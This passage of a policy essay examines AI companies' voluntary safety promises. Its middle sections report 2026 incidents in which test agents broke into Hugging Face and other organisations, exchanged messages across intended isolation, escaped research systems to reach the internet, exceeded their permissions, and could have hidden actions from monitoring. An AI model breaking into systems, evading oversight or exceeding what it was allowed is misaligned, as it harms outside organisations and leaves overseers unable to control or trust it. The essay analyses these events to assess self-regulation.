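Anthropic's promise still did some good in the two years and five months it lasted. Anthropic says the promise pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, which it put into use in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. The company dropped the promise before reaching the levels where compliance might have become impossible. Food companies had similarly refused modified potatoes, which were easy to replace, but kept modified soya.

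Anthropic has replaced the promise with published safety goals that it calls "nonbinding", and it grades its own progress towards them. It also reports on the risks of its models every three to six months and will submit some of those reports to outside reviewers. Outsiders can now see more easily when its safeguards fall short, but Anthropic no longer has to stop when they do.

### The break-ins of 2026

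Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. AI agents carry out tasks over many steps without a person directing each one. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

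On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. It reported a fourth incident in September. Meta has disclosed a similar intrusion during testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. In late September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed American government websites over the summer.

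OpenAI and Anthropic responded by holding back several kinds of work. Much of it was reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for succeeding.

| Company and date | What it held back | What had happened | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release, and its largest planned training run | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that its new model, Astra, had Critical hacking ability | Two weeks for the models; until 28 August for the largest run |
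| Anthropic, announced 31 August | External hacking tests and riskier training environments | Its own models' intrusions | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A model in training had reached the internet | 11 days |
| OpenAI, reported 28 September | The October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it had permission to do | No new date given at the time |

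During its September pause in training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found ways to move between systems and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the faults and resumed training on 1 October, but did not announce this until 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

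On 22 October the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, posted on 18 November, describes controls for research and internal use as well as for public release.

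### Why the companies stopped

OpenAI's framework deserves some of the credit for the company's caution with its Astra model. On 7 August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had Critical hacking ability. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework then required the company to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI acted on uncertain evidence, which suggests that a threshold can be useful even when a company cannot tell whether a model has crossed it.

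The same framework had not prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI says Astra was not involved in the attack, and the company had not rated any earlier model Critical, so its promise of safeguards during development did not yet apply to the agents that escaped. OpenAI's monitoring also did not cover every test and training run in which models could use tools.

Security was probably the main reason for the August pause, because OpenAI could not be confident that its agents would stay where it put them. Immediately after the break-in, it stopped frontier models in its research systems from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. Engineers would do this to contain a leak, and few customers would have noticed. OpenAI also had legal reasons to act, since breaking into computers is a crime in most countries and victims can sue. The pause therefore counts only partly as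 reputational self-regulation. The same is largely true of Anthropic, although its reputation for caution gave it more to lose from a second round of intrusions.

By September both companies were also under political pressure. In June the US Commerce Department, citing national security, had forced Anthropic to suspend a new model, Fable 5, within days of release. It later placed similar restrictions on an OpenAI model. The Federal Trade Commission had begun investigating the leading AI companies, and Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. Another escape could have led to much harsher government action.

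NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Frontier AI Training Over Safety Concerns After Hugging Face Breach* noted that OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. The sale could have discouraged a pause, which would delay the growth investors pay for. But it could also have encouraged one, because a second serious break-in just before the sale could have frightened investors off.

There is less public evidence that staff forced either company to stop. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September, warning that AI could kill everyone, but Anthropic had already announced its pause. Employees may have pressed their managers privately.

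Altman said OpenAI paused because it had committed to intervene when its models' abilities outpaced its safety work, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. A chief executive would say this whatever the real reason. The September pause is better evidence of sincere concern. An agent had gained limited internet access and queried another chatbot, and OpenAI said it had contained the incident. A company concerned only with its image could have repaired the fault and kept training, but OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models for 11 days. Still, it was under so much scrutiny that month that pausing was also in its own interest.

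The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra looks more like ordinary business. An agent that exceeds its permissions is likely to harm the customer using it before anyone else. OpenAI would have had a strong reason to delay such a product even if it had cared only about sales.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI says its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has not published an amount. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the models it covers. At that rate, for every $100 million the company spends on running monitored models, it would spend about another $20 million on monitoring them.

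OpenAI's revenue was running at $40 billion a year in August. If Astra would raise that by 10%, a figure assumed here for illustration, a two-week delay would cost about $150 million in sales. This is roughly 17 times the value of the Maven contract that Google gave up in 2018, and much more than Amazon lost by refusing to sell facial recognition to the police. But it is only 0.4% of OpenAI's annual revenue, and the company still began releasing Astra on 3 September.

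A longer pause would have cost more, because customers could have moved to competitors that kept going. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the two companies in August. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause. Eleven days is too short for many customers to switch, so the 2026 pauses cannot show whether a company would hold back for a year while its rivals advanced.

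### Whether customers punished anyone

OpenAI's revenue kept rising after the July 2026 break-in. Its annualized revenue was more than $20 billion in 2025 and above $40 billion by mid-August 2026. In late September, Axios put it near $70 billion.

These figures are unaudited, and the last one came from unnamed sources. Annualised revenue is also usually just one recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, so $40 billion implies about $3.3 billion a month, and $70 billion about $5.8 billion. OpenAI's monthly sales would have had to grow by three-quarters in under seven weeks, which is possible but so fast that the two reports may not have measured the same thing.

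The release of Astra in September makes the figures even harder to interpret. If the break-in had driven away 5% of OpenAI's business, revenue without it would have been almost $74 billion instead of $70 billion, and outsiders could not have seen the difference. The figures therefore rule out a mass departure of customers but not a modest loss.

User and revenue figures don't show how customers reacted either. OpenAI's count of weekly users dates from October 2025, before the break-in. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to a source who spoke to Reuters, but Anthropic first disclosed its own intrusions at about that time, too late for the figure to reflect any response.

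Investors do not seem to have punished OpenAI either. In late September Bloomberg reported that the company was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Investors had not necessarily agreed to that valuation, but a company whose reputation had collapsed would have been unlikely to ask for so much.

This fits the earlier evidence about pollution. Hugging Face and the other targets were harmed, while ChatGPT subscribers received the same service as before. Business customers had more reason to worry, because they might give similar agents access to their own systems, but many of them also wanted the most capable model. Switching to one of OpenAI's rivals was not clearly safer, since Anthropic and Meta had disclosed intrusions of their own.

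### Who discovered the intrusions, and how late

OpenAI publicly identified its agents as the attackers only after Hugging Face had reported the break-in. If Hugging Face had not noticed and reported the attack, the public might have learned of it much later. Anthropic's disclosure at the end of July came more than three months after the earliest test involved, and ten days after OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

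By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. It found the activity by reviewing its own records after the Hugging Face attack. Some of the activity may have been minor, so the agents did not necessarily break into every organisation. Many of the organisations had apparently either not noticed the activity or not known whom to blame.

Much of the danger from AI arises where customers cannot see it. A model can cause harm during training or testing, months before it goes on sale. Kierans and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods to speed up their own research, with less and less human supervision. Regulators would not see this either unless the company told them or was required to give them access.

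Companies deserve some credit for disclosure. Anthropic reported intrusions that the victims had not made public, and OpenAI let METR and Redwood study its systems and publish criticism. But a company that discloses an intrusion risks lawsuits and bad headlines that it might have avoided by staying silent. If only the companies that disclose suffer, concern for reputation discourages the disclosures people need to judge companies.

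### Holding back alone or under common rules

The events of 2026 strengthened the case for relying on companies. OpenAI stopped valuable work twice, delayed its largest training run and gave up a planned release, although its customers were not leaving. Anthropic paused some of its training six months after removing the promise that might have required it. According to the Future of Life Institute, both companies had said they supported an option to pause only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify, but in August each stopped some work without waiting for the others.

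But these were short, partial pauses to repair faults that had already caused harm. They are little evidence that a company would stop for long over a danger that had not yet caused harm, and the companies say they should not have to do so alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the speed of development across the industry, and cooperating with other countries. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could come to resemble the inspectors that nuclear utilities accept, if they can report their findings to somebody with the power to act.

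OpenAI then went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, arguing that companies should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before they continue it. Ideally they would do so with a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI admits that it cannot yet make one as rigorous for AI.

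Like the DNA synthesis companies, AI companies may be sincere in asking for rules that would benefit them. Asking for rules can also be an easy way to postpone a sacrifice, especially when the proposal does not say what would trigger a pause or who would end it. Not every company wants a slowdown. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested in September that the industry did not need one, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

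The American government has so far preferred another pledge. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord under which the companies will set up internal controls and a board committee, and appoint an external auditor. An auditor could discover problems that customers never see. But the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company can abandon it, as Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause.

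Some states have stricter laws. California requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, which a company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 13 minutes. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has a law on audits.

The European Union has more power over the companies. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of models that pose a "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations does. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue, or up to $1.2 billion for a company that takes in $40 billion.

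Even an unenforceable promise may carry some weight in court. Kierans and colleagues explain that American judges decide whether a company was negligent by asking what precautions were reasonable, and can find against it even if the whole industry was equally careless. In a 1932 case, a court held a tugboat's owner responsible for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio, although most tugboats had none. A victim of an AI company could point to published safety standards that the company ignored. But a lawsuit helps only after the harm has happened, and only if the company can pay for it.

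The new laws also leave the companies considerable freedom over their strongest promises. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and kept its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. Separating the obligations this way is sensible, but it may let a company weaken its voluntary promise to stop a dangerous model without breaking the rules that regulators can enforce.
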